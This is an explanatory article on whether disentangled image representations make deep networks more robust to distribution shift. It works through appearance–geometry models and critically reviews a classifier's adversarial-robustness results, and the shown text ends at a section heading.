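# Disentangled representations and out-of-distribution robustness in deep networks

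## What it means to separate factors, and what counts as out-of-distribution

A deep network that recognises objects turns an image, layer by layer, into a list of numbers, called its representation or code, and its last step computes an answer from that list. In a disentangled representation, each cause of the image, such as an object's shape, colour, pose or lighting, affects its own part of the code and leaves the other parts unchanged. Networks usually do well on new images that resemble their training images, but often do much worse when the background, style or lighting changes. Many researchers have expected networks with disentangled codes to perform better under such changes, and much of the interest in these codes comes from that expectation.

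These causes are usually called factors of variation. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, describe an image as the product of interacting light sources, object shapes and surface materials. For example, a shadow that falls across an object can create the illusion of an edge. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) uses photographs of faces as an example. Identity and expression both alter the pixels, and identity may account for most of the difference between two photographs even when the task is to recognise the expression.

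### Two shapes in two colours

If each image in a set shows a square or a circle, in red or blue, the images vary in two factors, shape and colour. Each factor has two values, so there are four kinds of image. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a code, and a decoder is a network that turns the code back into an image. A linear readout is a classifier that multiplies each entry of the code by a weight, adds up the results and, for example, classifies the image as a square if the total is positive. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, restrict the readout to be linear because a sufficiently powerful one could memorise which code goes with which answer, which would make almost any encoder look good.

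Write the shape as +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and the colour as +1 for red and −1 for blue. Here are three codes an encoder might produce, each with two entries:

| Image | Separate (shape, colour) | Rotated (shape + colour, shape − colour) | Mixed (shape × colour, colour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Blue square | (1, −1) | (0, 2) | (−1, −1) |
| Red circle | (−1, 1) | (0, −2) | (−1, 1) |
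| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) | (1, −1) |

All three codes carry the same information, because each identifies the image exactly. In the separate code, repainting a square changes only the second entry. The mixed code is entangled because the effect of colour depends on the shape. Repainting a red square blue lowers both entries, while repainting a red circle blue raises the first and lowers the second. No weighted sum of the mixed entries sorts all four kinds of image by shape. The shape is harder to extract but still present, since a nonlinear readout could recover it by multiplying the two entries.

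In the rotated code, both entries change when either the colour or the shape changes. But a change of colour always moves the code along one line, and a change of shape always moves it along another line at a right angle to the first. A linear readout recovers the shape by adding the entries. This is a factorised code, meaning that different factors change it along directions that do not overlap. Neuroscientists use the same idea to describe populations of cells, with a formula that measures how factorised the code is.

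### What authors mean by "disentangled"

Researchers differ on whether the rotated code counts as disentangled. The strictest definition requires one unit (a single entry) per factor, which the rotated code does not have. A looser definition allows each factor a block of several entries. *GDLAM* (2026), a model that learns codes for robot actions, divides its code into four such blocks. The loosest definition requires only non-overlapping directions, which may run across all the entries.

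Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, tried to settle the matter with mathematics. Their starting point is the set of changes one can make to the world, such as moving an object sideways or shifting its hue. Suppose these changes form a group G that splits into independent subgroups, G = G₁ × … × Gₙ, one for each factor. Let f be the map from states of the world to codes. The code is disentangled if it meets two conditions:

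- Changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying a matching change to the code: f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every change g and every state w.
- The code space splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ such that the changes in Gᵢ affect Zᵢ and leave every other part fixed.

The definition does not fix how many dimensions a part has or require it to line up with particular entries, so the rotated code satisfies it. So does a code that stores hue as a point on a circle, which takes two numbers. The definition also rules out some separations. Turning an object by 90° about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order, so rotations in three dimensions do not split into three independent subgroups. They have to share one part of the code, although that part can still be separate from colour.

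Higgins and colleagues found that earlier researchers agreed that one entry of a code should not mix several factors. They also found that those researchers disagreed on whether a factor may occupy several entries, and on whether a linear readout must be able to recover it. Researchers build these choices into the scores they use to measure disentanglement, so the same codes can rank differently in two papers.

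Another common definition requires the factors to be statistically independent. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) contrasts this with the definition based on symmetry. Independence concerns how often values occur together in the data, whereas the definition from Higgins and colleagues concerns how the code changes when one factor changes. The difference matters when factors correlate. If nearly all squares are red, the two entries of the separate code are correlated across the dataset, but repainting a square still changes only one of them. Factors can also cause one another. In an example from *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the angle of a swinging pendulum and the position of a lamp determine the shadow.

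Invariance differs from disentanglement. Deleting the colour entry from the separate code makes the code invariant to colour, so red squares and blue squares get the same code. That suits a shape classifier but is useless for a later task that needs the colour. For Bengio and colleagues, the central difference is whether the code preserves information. They recommend separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as possible, because it is hard to know in advance which factors a task will need. Higgins and colleagues point out that some authors use "disentangling" to mean removing irrelevant factors, so a paper with the word in its title may describe either kind of method.

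### Five kinds of shift

A test is out-of-distribution (OOD) when its inputs come from a different distribution than the training data. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a survey of robot learning, writes this condition as D_train ≠ D_test. The term covers at least five kinds of shift, so a claim of "better OOD robustness" means little until the reader knows what shifted.

Image corruption, such as noise, blur or heavy compression, degrades the picture without changing the scene. A change of style or domain alters how the whole image is made, as when a model trained on photographs is given pencil sketches, or a robot trained in a simulator has to use a real camera.

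An unseen combination is a test input whose factor values all occurred in training, but never together. If the training set contains red squares, blue squares and red circles, then a blue circle is an unseen combination. Correct performance on such inputs is called compositional generalisation. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (Dittadi, 2022) describes a training set with cities by day and by night but mountains only by day, and a test photograph of mountains at night. An unseen value is a factor value that never occurred in training, such as the colour green in the shapes example. Dittadi's example is lighting that stays constant in training and changes at test.

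The last kind, an adversarial perturbation, is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network err. It can affect the output much more than random noise of the same size. For example, a linear readout might be applied directly to 10,000 pixels, with weights of equal magnitude, and every pixel changed by the same tiny amount. If the directions of change are random, most of the effects cancel, and the output typically shifts by about √10,000 = 100 times the effect of a single pixel. If an attacker matches each direction to the sign of the weight, all 10,000 effects add up, and the output shifts about 100 times as far as it typically does under random changes.

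So there is no reason to expect one remedy to work for every kind of shift. Training on restyled images may teach a classifier to rely less on texture, but it provides no information about unseen poses. Training with random noise may help against noise but leave the network vulnerable to perturbations chosen by an attacker. A disentangled code seems best suited to unseen combinations, because the encoder has seen every value in training. An unseen value is new to the encoder itself, and the resulting errors may affect more than one part of the code. Dittadi notes that under new lighting, for example, the code may also misrepresent other relevant facts about the image. Corruptions and attacks change the pixels before the encoder separates the factors, so giving colour its own entry in the code does not prevent a perturbation from directly changing the shape entry.

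The boundaries between types of distribution shift are not always clear. A night photograph of mountains contains an unseen value if all the training images were taken in daylight, but an unseen combination if the training set includes night images of other scenes. A sketch changes the style and may also introduce textures absent from the training data.

### The case for expecting a benefit

The argument for separation goes back at least to Bengio and colleagues, who wrote that separating factors should make a representation "significantly more robust" to the variation in natural data. Factors in the world tend to change independently, and only a few at a time, so each change moves only a few entries of a disentangled code. A readout that uses only the entries for the factor it needs therefore gives the same answer when other factors change.

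The number of possible combinations gives another reason to separate factors. With k factors of n values each, there are nᵏ combinations. Wang and colleagues illustrate factors with Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes that vary in object size, object shape, object colour, wall colour, floor colour and viewing angle. Six factors with ten values each would give a million combinations, far more than most datasets could cover evenly, but only sixty individual factor values. If a network can learn each factor on its own and reuse what it has learned, it needs to see only a small share of the combinations. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) adds that new tasks should become easier to learn, because a readout would need only a few entries of the representation and could find them quickly.

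Some recent results suggest that separated representations generalise better. In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026), classifiers trained on a separated code generalised better than classifiers trained on the entangled input the code was derived from, and their lead grew in a more demanding test. *GDLAM* had the smallest increase in error of the models in its comparison when the test data moved out of distribution. But it also had the lowest error to begin with, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the four blocks. Uselis and colleagues describe the wider evidence linking disentanglement to compositional generalisation as mixed.

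The argument holds only if the encoder keeps the factors separate on the new images, which depends on the kind of shift. The readout must also put its weights on the factors relevant to the task.

### When colour predicts shape

In the example of squares and circles, the task is to name the shape. Red squares and blue circles make up 95% of the training images but only 5% of the test images. A classifier that predicts "square" for red and "circle" for blue is therefore 95% accurate in training and 5% accurate on the test set. All four combinations of shape and colour occur in training, so the test set changes only their proportions. If the training images were all red squares and blue circles, then blue squares and red circles would be unseen combinations.

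A classifier given the separate code can ignore colour just by setting the weight on the colour entry to zero. No choice of weights would achieve this with the mixed code. But this doesn't guarantee that training will set that weight to zero.

Suppose the encoder misreads one shape in ten, perhaps because some of the drawings are rough, and that these mistakes have nothing to do with colour. The shape entry is then right 90% of the time. The colour entry agrees with the true shape 95% of the time, which makes it the better clue in the training set. The best linear readout weights each entry by the logarithm of its odds of being right:

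- shape: ln(0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 2.20
- colour: ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94

The readout follows colour on every image, because colour outweighs the other entry by 2.94 to 2.20 whenever the two disagree. Its accuracy therefore falls from 95% on the training set to 5% on the test set, even though the code separates the two factors perfectly. A readout with zero weight on colour would have scored 90% on both sets, but it would have looked worse on the training set.

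If the shape entry were never wrong, ordinary training from zero weights would put more weight on shape than on colour, and the classifier would pass both tests. The classifier runs into trouble when the irrelevant factor predicts the label more reliably than the relevant one, or is easier to learn.

In the benchmark from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), handwritten digits are coloured red or green, and a classifier must decide whether each digit is low (0–4) or high (5–9). *Fishr* (2021) gives the figures. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can reach 75% accuracy. Green goes with the label "high" in 90% of cases in one training set, 80% in another and 10% in the test set. A classifier trained in the ordinary way learns to use the colour and fails when the link reverses.

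*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports a similar result with photographs. It uses Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with bird and background matching in 95% of the training images. The network's accuracy was 73.8% on the pairing of bird and background it handled worst, but 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey. When bird and background matched in all the training images, accuracy was 38.4% on the worst pairing and 94% against grey. The networks had evidently learned what the birds look like, but their final layers gave too much weight to the background. Prior training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, may partly explain why these networks could recognize birds, but Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern on simpler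 images without it.

They kept the code and retrained only the last layer, on a small set of images in which bird and background are uncorrelated. In the example above, this amounts to a training set where colour agrees with shape half the time. The weight on colour becomes ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, and the readout scores 90% regardless of colour. The fix is less complete on real data. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that, on medical data, the method can raise accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. It also needs balanced images, which can be collected only after someone has noticed that the background is the problem.

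## Splitting an image into appearance and a deformation

The codes for the squares and circles were separate because someone wrote them that way. For photographs, a network has to produce the code, and one way to keep the parts of that code separate is to build the separation into the model. One part of the model holds appearance (colour, texture and shading) and another holds geometry (shape, position, pose and deformation). The model can only produce an image by combining the two.

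### The active appearance model

The idea is older than deep learning. In 1998 Cootes, Edwards and Taylor, in *Active Appearance Models*, described a statistical model of faces and other objects that keeps shape and grey levels in separate components. Cootes, Taylor and Edwards (2001) build it as follows:

1. A person marks the same landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, on every training face. The coordinates of one face's landmarks form a list x.
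2. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these lists vary most. A few numbers b_s then describe a face's shape as a departure from the average, x ≈ x̄ + P_s·b_s, where the columns of P_s are those directions.
3. A warp moves the pixels of each face until its landmarks sit at the average positions. Every mouth corner now lies at the same place in every picture.
4. The pixel values of each warped face form a second list g, which the authors rescale to remove differences in overall brightness and contrast. A second principal component analysis gives g ≈ ḡ + P_g·b_g.

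The warp in the third step separates the two sets of numbers. Without it, a mouth that sits slightly lower would change many pixel values, and the pixel analysis would record a change of position as a change of colour. To draw a face, the model builds the pixels from b_g at the average shape and then warps them to the landmarks given by b_s.

Cootes and colleagues then partly undid the separation by adding a last step that merges the two sets of numbers into one, because shape and texture correlate across faces. Neuroscientists who later used the model to describe face cells in monkeys kept the two sets apart.

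### A network that paints and a network that moves pixels

The active appearance model needs landmarks placed by hand. Xing, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Deformable Generator Networks*, did without them. Their model starts from two independent lists of 64 random numbers, an appearance code Zᵃ and a geometry code Zᵍ. One network, the appearance generator, turns Zᵃ into an undeformed image Xₐ. A second network, the geometric generator, turns Zᵍ into two numbers for every pixel, a horizontal displacement dx and a vertical displacement dy. To fill in the pixel at (x, y) of the final image, the warp looks up the undeformed image at

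(u, v) = (x + dx, y + dy)

This point usually falls between pixels, so the warp takes a weighted average of the four pixels around it, a procedure called bilinear interpolation:

X(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Xₐ(i, j) · max(0, 1 − |u − i|) · max(0, 1 − |v − j|)

Suppose the geometric generator outputs dx = 1.25 and dy = −0.5 for the pixel at (10, 20). The warp then looks up the point (11.25, 19.5). Every pixel more than one step away has zero weight, which leaves four:

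| Source pixel | Brightness | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 19) | 80 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 30 |
| (12, 19) | 160 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 20 |
| (11, 20) | 120 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 45 |
| (12, 20) | 200 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 25 |

The final image has brightness 120 at (10, 20). A slightly larger dx would give slightly more weight to the two brighter pixels on the right. The brightness changes smoothly with the displacement, so ordinary gradient training can adjust the geometric generator as well as the appearance generator.

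The model has no encoder, so Xing and colleagues search for a pair of codes that reproduces each training image. They repeatedly adjust the codes to reduce the pixel error, adding a little random noise each time. They then adjust both networks to reduce the remaining error, and repeat the whole process. A new photograph requires the same kind of search, which took 300 steps in one of their experiments.

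They trained the model on 10,000 photographs of celebrities. The people in the photographs face in various directions, but the appearance generator learned to draw faces from the front, and the geometric generator learned to turn, tilt and widen them.

In another experiment, which was close to a test on new viewpoints, Xing and colleagues froze the geometric generator, retrained the appearance generator on 1,000 frontal faces from a second dataset, and measured how well the model reconstructed faces from that dataset at other angles. The mean squared error was 46.1 for frontal views and 89.9 for faces turned by 30°. A variational autoencoder, a standard network that compresses images and redraws them, had errors of 48.8 and 111.0. The separation therefore helped most on the turned faces, though the error still nearly doubled. The comparison favours the deformable model in one respect, because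 its knowledge of turned faces was stored in the frozen network, while retraining on frontal views could have erased the same knowledge from the autoencoder. Being able to freeze one factor is an advantage of the separation, but the experiment doesn't show that the codes themselves are more robust.

### What enforces the split

Xing and colleagues argue that the structure of the model separates colour from geometry, because displacements move pixels without changing their values. This guarantees the separation only partly. The appearance generator can produce any image, including a face that is already turned, and if displacements can be arbitrarily large, the warp can rearrange the pixels into a different picture.

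Shu, Sahasrabudhe and colleagues (2018) found in *Deforming Autoencoders* that unrestricted warps did go wrong in this way, enlarging small areas or scattering a connected texture across the image. Their model uses the same kind of lookup as the deformable generator, but an encoder produces the two-part code directly, so no search is needed. One decoder turns the first part into a texture, and another turns the second into a warp.

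The second decoder outputs the step from each lookup position to the next, rather than the positions themselves, and the model sets negative steps to zero. For example, steps of 1, 2 and 0.5 give positions 1, 3 and 3.5. Because the lookup never moves backwards, the warp cannot fold the image over. Shu and colleagues also cap the size of the steps and penalise abrupt changes between them.

They checked the warps by using them to locate the eyes, nose and mouth corners. The average error was 5.96% of the distance between the eyes. It rose to 9.93% when the decoder predicted displacements directly, and to 10.24% when they dropped the penalties on the warp. The restrictions therefore improve the geometry, but this test doesn't measure how much geometry remains in the texture code.

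For that, Shu and colleagues rely on a short texture code. If the code has too few numbers to describe both the look of a face and its pose, the model can reduce its error only by putting the pose into the warp. In the extreme case, they gave the texture code no numbers and trained on images of one person making different expressions. The model then had to use the same texture for every image and produce all the expressions with the warp. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Part Segmentation through Disentangling Appearance and Shape*, also pass the appearance code through a bottleneck to avoid degenerate solutions. However, a short code can hold less detail about appearance.

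*Unsupervised Part-Based Disentangling of Object Shape and Appearance* (Lorenz, Bereska and colleagues, 2019) enforces the split through the training task. The model describes an object as a set of parts, such as a person's head, torso and legs. Each part has a map of where it lies and a list of numbers for how it looks. Training uses two altered copies of each image x. One copy, a(x), has different brightness, contrast and hue, and the other, x∘s, has its pixels moved by a smooth random warp s. The network extracts the parts' shapes from the recoloured copy and their appearance from the warped copy, and is trained to reconstruct the original image from them.

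Any colour that leaks into the shape maps is the wrong colour, and any position that leaks into the appearance numbers is the wrong position, so both kinds of leak increase the training error. With σᵢ for the shape map of part i and αᵢ for its appearance, the aim is

- αᵢ(x∘s) = αᵢ(x): moving the pixels leaves the appearance unchanged,
- σᵢ(a(x)) = σᵢ(x): recolouring leaves the shape unchanged,
- σᵢ(x∘s) = σᵢ(x)∘s: moving the pixels moves the shape map with them.

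Before redrawing, the model also reduces each shape map to a centre and a spread, roughly an ellipse, which leaves little room for other information. However, training only penalises leaks into the shape maps when the leaked property is one that training alters. Changes in brightness, contrast and hue don't turn stripes into spots, so the second condition doesn't directly keep patterns out of the maps.

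All these models produce two blocks of numbers, and each block still mixes several factors. The appearance block, for example, includes lighting, skin colour and facial hair. Shu and colleagues also built a variant that splits the texture into shading, which they require to vary smoothly, and the surface's own colour. The split worked on faces the model had already aligned, but failed in an ordinary autoencoder without the warp.

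### One image, two explanations

In the worked example, the model gave the pixel a brightness of 120. Suppose its brightness in the photograph is 128. Brightness in the undeformed image rises by 80 per pixel to the right, so raising dx from 1.25 to 1.35 would fix the error. Brightening the four source pixels by 8 would also fix it, so the pixel error alone can't determine whether the geometry or the appearance should change.

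The same ambiguity affects whole features of an image. *Disentangled3D* (Tewari, B R and colleagues, 2022) presents a three-dimensional model of this kind. Its geometry network moves each point x of an object to a matching point in a shared template, x′ = x + N_G(x, z_G). They restricted the output N_G to three numbers per point because the corresponding network in earlier models passed on a much longer list, which could encode colour.

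But Tewari and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't settle every case. An open mouth can be modeled as a deformation of a closed one, or as a closed mouth with an open one painted over it. Both give realistic pictures, and the training data was single photographs, with no three-dimensional measurements to show which is right. When the appearance network was too large, it tended to paint expressions such as an open mouth, because that was easier to learn than deforming the face. To counter this, they balanced the depths of the two networks.

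Xing and colleagues had the same problem. Their two generators jointly fit each training image, and whichever learns faster captures factors that belong to the other. To counter this, they gave each layer of the appearance generator 0.625 times as many filters as the matching layer of the geometric generator. For video, they instead scaled the weights of the two networks.

So the boundary between appearance and geometry depends partly on settings that researchers choose. This matters for robustness because a classifier that ignores the appearance code to resist changes of colour would also miss the open mouth if the model had encoded it as appearance.

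### Swapping codes between images

Researchers usually check the split by generating a new image from the appearance code of one image and the geometry code of another. This test can detect a mixed code, as the shapes example shows. In the separate code, a red square is (1, 1) and a blue circle is (−1, −1). Combining the square's first entry with the circle's second gives (1, −1), which is a blue square, as it should be. In the mixed code, a red square is (1, 1) and a blue circle is (1, −1), so the same swap gives (1, −1), which is the original blue circle instead of a blue square.

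Xing and colleagues did this with seven celebrity faces that were not in the training data. Pose followed the geometry code, while colour and lighting followed the appearance code. The generated faces lost the finer details of identity, which the researchers attributed to the limited features the model could learn from 10,000 images.

Lorenz and colleagues measured how well the swap worked by generating images of people from a fashion dataset in other people's poses. A recognition system's first match was the right person for 89.4% of the images, against 87.5% for VU-Net, an earlier model that is given the poses. A pose estimator placed 85.6% of body points close to their targets (within 2.5% of the image diagonal), against 95.2% for VU-Net. VU-Net had an advantage on the second measure because it was trained on poses from the same estimator.

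A successful swap shows that the generated image follows the right code, but a swap can succeed even when a code contains information about the other factor, because the decoder can ignore that information. A classifier that takes the code as input could still depend on it.

Xing and colleagues also examined the codes themselves, using photographs of faces from five angles between −30° and 30°. They averaged each entry of the code over 100 photographs per angle and measured how closely the averages followed the angle. Entries of the geometry code generally followed it much more closely than entries of the appearance code. The measure only detects entries that rise or fall steadily with the angle. An entry that grew as the head turned in either direction would score zero, even though it contains information about pose. Xing and colleagues caution against expecting a perfect split, since people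 differ in shape as well as colouring, and a change of view can alter the lighting.

### Recognition with separate codes

Codes that reconstruct faces well don't necessarily work well for recognition. Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Deep Face Recognition via Disentangling Appearance and Geometry*, argue that codes from autoencoders such as those of Shu and colleagues contain too little information about identity to compete in face recognition. They kept the warp but used it to prepare training images, and their network doesn't have to reconstruct faces.

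For each training face A, they search 1,000 randomly chosen faces of other people for the one whose 68 landmarks lie closest to A's. Call this face B. They then warp B so that its landmarks match A's exactly, which gives a third face B*, with the geometry of A and the appearance of B. The network computes a geometry code g and an appearance code a, and a final layer f combines them. Training imposes three conditions:

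- g(A) ≈ g(B*), because the landmarks of A and B* coincide.
- a(B) ≈ a(B*), because B* consists of B's pixels.
- f(a, g) must identify the person in both A and B.

Giving every face the same geometry code would satisfy the first condition, so they also push g(A) and g(B) apart by an amount that depends on how much the landmarks differ. Appearance has no corresponding rule, because two people with similar landmarks may or may not look alike.

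MegaFace, which tests whether a system can find the right person among more than a million photographs, provides the clearest measure of the gain. Dabouei and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with training on a larger dataset, to account for the extra images that warping creates. Softmax is the standard training objective for classifiers, and SphereFace and CosFace are variants that push the codes of different people further apart.

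| Objective | Ordinary training | Larger dataset | Separate codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 54.88% | 58.90% | 60.73% |
| SphereFace | 73.19% | 74.66% | 75.28% |
| CosFace | 77.15% | 78.31% | 79.24% |

The separate codes give the best result in every row, but the larger dataset by itself accounts for more than half of each gain. The remaining 0.6 to 1.8 points may not all come from the separation. The larger dataset added photographs of other people but no warped faces, so the comparison can't distinguish the benefit of separate codes from the benefit of training on warped faces.

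Dabouei and colleagues also tested each code alone on LFW, a benchmark for deciding whether two photographs show the same person. With CosFace, accuracy was 68.56% for the appearance code, 87.45% for the geometry code and 99.59% for the two combined. Xing and colleagues, by contrast, treat identity as part of appearance. Identity evidently affects both the layout of a face and its colouring, so splitting an image into appearance and geometry does not isolate identity.

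Splitting an image into appearance and deformation works better for expression. Xing and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise expressions and tested it on videos of people who were not in the training data. It reached 92.0% accuracy using the displacements of the pixels, compared with 87.7% for the best competing method. It reached only 85.5% using the geometry codes that generate those displacements.

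These tests use new people, and none includes adversarial perturbations or image corruptions. Xing and colleagues cited earlier work for the claim that disentangled codes resist attacks, but did not test it. Duan and colleagues tested a classifier with separate appearance and geometry codes against attacks.

### A 2026 image generator

*DAGS* (Mohan Kumar, Andrysiak and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split to control an image generator. It adds two small encoders to an existing generator, whose four billion parameters stay unchanged. The geometry encoder receives the depth and orientation of every visible surface. The appearance encoder receives surface colours, a noisy rendering of the scene and an estimate of its lighting. Because computer graphics software supplies these inputs, the model doesn't have to learn the split from photographs.

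The authors ran a version of the swap test on both factors. When they rotated the hue of the lighting, the output colours followed at about 0.93 of the correct rate, and the estimated geometry barely changed. The evidence was weaker when they kept the appearance inputs and substituted the geometry of a later frame. The median score over nine scenes was 0.57, on a scale where 1 means the output follows the new geometry and 0.5 is inconclusive. Scores were higher, at 0.71 to 0.84, in three scenes with a lot of movement, where the two frames differed more.

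The appearance input also contains some information about geometry. With the geometry encoder switched off, adding surface colours reduced the depth error in seven of the nine scenes, often by half, because the edges of coloured regions tend to coincide with the edges of objects.

Mohan Kumar and colleagues measured image quality, control and flicker between frames. They did not test recognition, so their results provide no evidence that the split makes a classifier more robust. They trained the generator only on indoor scenes and report that its accuracy can fall on very different scenes.

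## An appearance and geometry classifier tested on attacks and new viewpoints

In *Disentangled Deep Autoencoding Regularization for Robust Image Classification* (2019), Duan, Min and colleagues used the split between appearance and geometry to train an ordinary image classifier. They tested it on adversarial perturbations and on objects photographed from new angles. They cite as inspiration a finding that separate regions of the monkey inferotemporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway for recognising objects, represent the shape and the appearance of faces.

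### Two codes and one classifier

An encoder turns each image I into an appearance code C_a and a geometry code C_g, and a classifier computes the class from both. During training, two decoders and a warp, which work as in the deformable generator, also redraw the image from the codes as a reconstruction X. All the parts train together to reduce

L = cross-entropy(ŷ, y) + λ·‖X − I‖

The cross-entropy is large when the prediction ŷ gives the correct class y a low probability, and ‖X − I‖ is the reconstruction error.

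A fuller version of the method adds a stretched, scaled or shifted copy I′ of each image, which the network must also classify and redraw. The loss gains a penalty γ·‖C_a − C_a′‖ on the difference between the two appearance codes, which discourages the network from encoding geometry in them. Duan and colleagues set both λ and γ to 1. Unlike Lorenz and colleagues, who also recoloured their images, they have no penalty to keep colour out of the geometry code.

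After training, they discard the decoders, leaving an encoder and a classifier. In most of the experiments, this network has exactly the same architecture as the plain network they compare it with, so any gain in robustness must come from the weights the encoder learned.

Duan and colleagues give two reasons to expect a gain. First, many encoders can classify the training images equally well, including some very erratic ones, and requiring the model to reconstruct the image rules out many of them. Second, separate codes should give the classifier cleaner information. Only the second reason involves disentanglement, since any autoencoder has to reconstruct its input. To distinguish the two effects, they removed parts of the method and measured how much of the gain remained.

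### Objects from new angles

The viewpoint test uses smallNORB, a set of photographs of 50 objects in five categories: animals, humans, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. Each object is photographed from 18 angles around it (azimuths) and nine heights (elevations). Duan and colleagues trained on a third of the azimuths or a third of the elevations, and tested on the others, using new objects from the same categories.

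Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 86.6% on new azimuths and from 78.8% to 85.3% on new elevations. The azimuth result is about the same as the 86.5% published for a capsule network, which models how an object's parts relate to the whole.

The elevation gain is probably smaller than it looks. The capsule network researchers had reported 82.2% for the same plain design, which would make the gain 3.1 points instead of 6.5. Duan and colleagues attribute their plain network's lower score to settings that the earlier paper left out, such as how much to vary brightness and contrast. On azimuth, their plain network did better than the published one. They report one figure per network, with no error range, and the test set contains only 25 objects, so a difference of about a point may not mean much.

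They also broke down the azimuth result:

| Training | Plain network | Two codes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 81.3% | 84.4% |
| With deformed copies | 84.8% | 85.3% |
| With deformed copies and the code penalty | not applicable | 86.6% |

On the original images, using two codes adds 3.1 points. Training the plain network on deformed copies adds slightly more, 3.5 points, and when both networks train on them, the advantage of the two codes shrinks to 0.5. The penalty on the appearance code then adds 1.3. Training on stretched and shifted images can therefore provide most of the split's benefit for new viewpoints. The gain from the penalty may come from having a separate appearance code, but a fair comparison would apply a similar penalty to part of the plain network's code, which Duan and colleagues did not try. They do not break down the gain for elevation, which was larger.

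### One-step and iterative attacks

The gains against adversarial perturbations look far more impressive. The main attack was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, and moves every pixel by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

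The gradient describes the loss only near the original image, so a large step may not change the loss as intended. The basic iterative method takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Both are white-box attacks, so the attacker knows the network's weights.

Duan and colleagues trained the networks on clean images and then attacked each one separately. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), photographs of 50 people from the celebrity dataset FaceScrub, and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

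| Dataset and attack | Size ε | Plain network | Two codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one step | 0.1 | 76.3% | 8.8% |
| MNIST, one step | 0.3 | 96.7% | 16.2% |
| MNIST, one step | 0.5 | 97.6% | 38.5% |
| MNIST, three steps | 0.05 | 88.3% | 34.7% |
| FaceScrub, one step | 0.05 | 82.2% | 38.9% |
| FaceScrub, iterative | 0.05 | 99.6% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10, one step | 0.1 | 29.5% | 19.0% |
| CIFAR-10, one step | 0.5 | 59.3% | 44.4% |
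| CIFAR-10, two steps | 0.1 | 40.3% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10, two steps | 0.5 | 88.4% | 86.7% |

On clean images, the method raised accuracy on FaceScrub from 74.2% to 79.8% and lowered error on CIFAR-10 from 8.5% to 8.2%.

To find out how much of the MNIST gain came from the split, Duan and colleagues removed the warp and kept the reconstruction. At size 0.3, reconstruction alone cut the attack's success from 96.7% to 43.8%, and adding the warp cut it to 16.2%. Reconstruction therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement at this size, nearly all of it at 0.1 (76.3% to 11.5%, then 8.8% with the warp), and about half at 0.5 (97.6% to 67.6%, then 38.5%). The split seems to matter most against large perturbations, but a one-step attack is least reliable there.

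### What the attacks missed

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 0.5 can turn any image into the same flat grey. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use this to show that no classifier can beat random guessing at that size, which is about 10% accuracy on ten digits. The classifier with two codes kept 61.5% accuracy, so for at least half the images, the one-step attack missed a perturbation that would have caused an error.

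The results at smaller sizes have the same problem. Three steps at size 0.05 fooled the two-code network 34.7% of the time. An attacker who may change each pixel by 0.3 may also change it by 0.05, so the true success rate at 0.3 is at least 34.7%, more than twice the 16.2% that the one-step attack found. (If 0.05 was the size of each step, the total change was still at most 0.15.)

Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on the one-step attack alone, since its inventors never meant it as a strong test. They recommend running iterative attacks until doubling the number of steps makes no difference. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel limited to a change of 8/255 (about 0.03), that generally takes up to 100 or 1,000 steps. Duan and colleagues used two or three steps on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the attack's success rate was still rising. Two steps of size 0.1 fooled the undefended CIFAR-10 network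 only 40.3% of the time. Duan and colleagues had rescaled the images, so 0.1 may be a smaller change than it sounds, but a test that an undefended network mostly passes is weak evidence that a defence works.

They also combined their method with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. One-step attacks of size 0.5 then succeeded 34.8% of the time, compared with 55.4% against a plain network trained the same way. But the training and test images were made with the same kind of one-step attack, and Carlini and colleagues note that networks can learn to defeat the particular attack they train on.

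Attacks that don't use the network's gradients gave much weaker support for the method. A local search, which changes an image piece by piece based on the network's output, fooled the two-code network 57.8% of the time after 150 rounds, against 62.5% for the plain one. Duan and colleagues saw "no noticeable advantage" over the plain network in transfer attacks, where the attacker designs perturbations against one network and tries them on another. They did not find this surprising, because perturbations transfer between many kinds of model. Carlini and colleagues, however, think a defence that fails to stop transferred attacks is probably not strong.

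### Gradient masking

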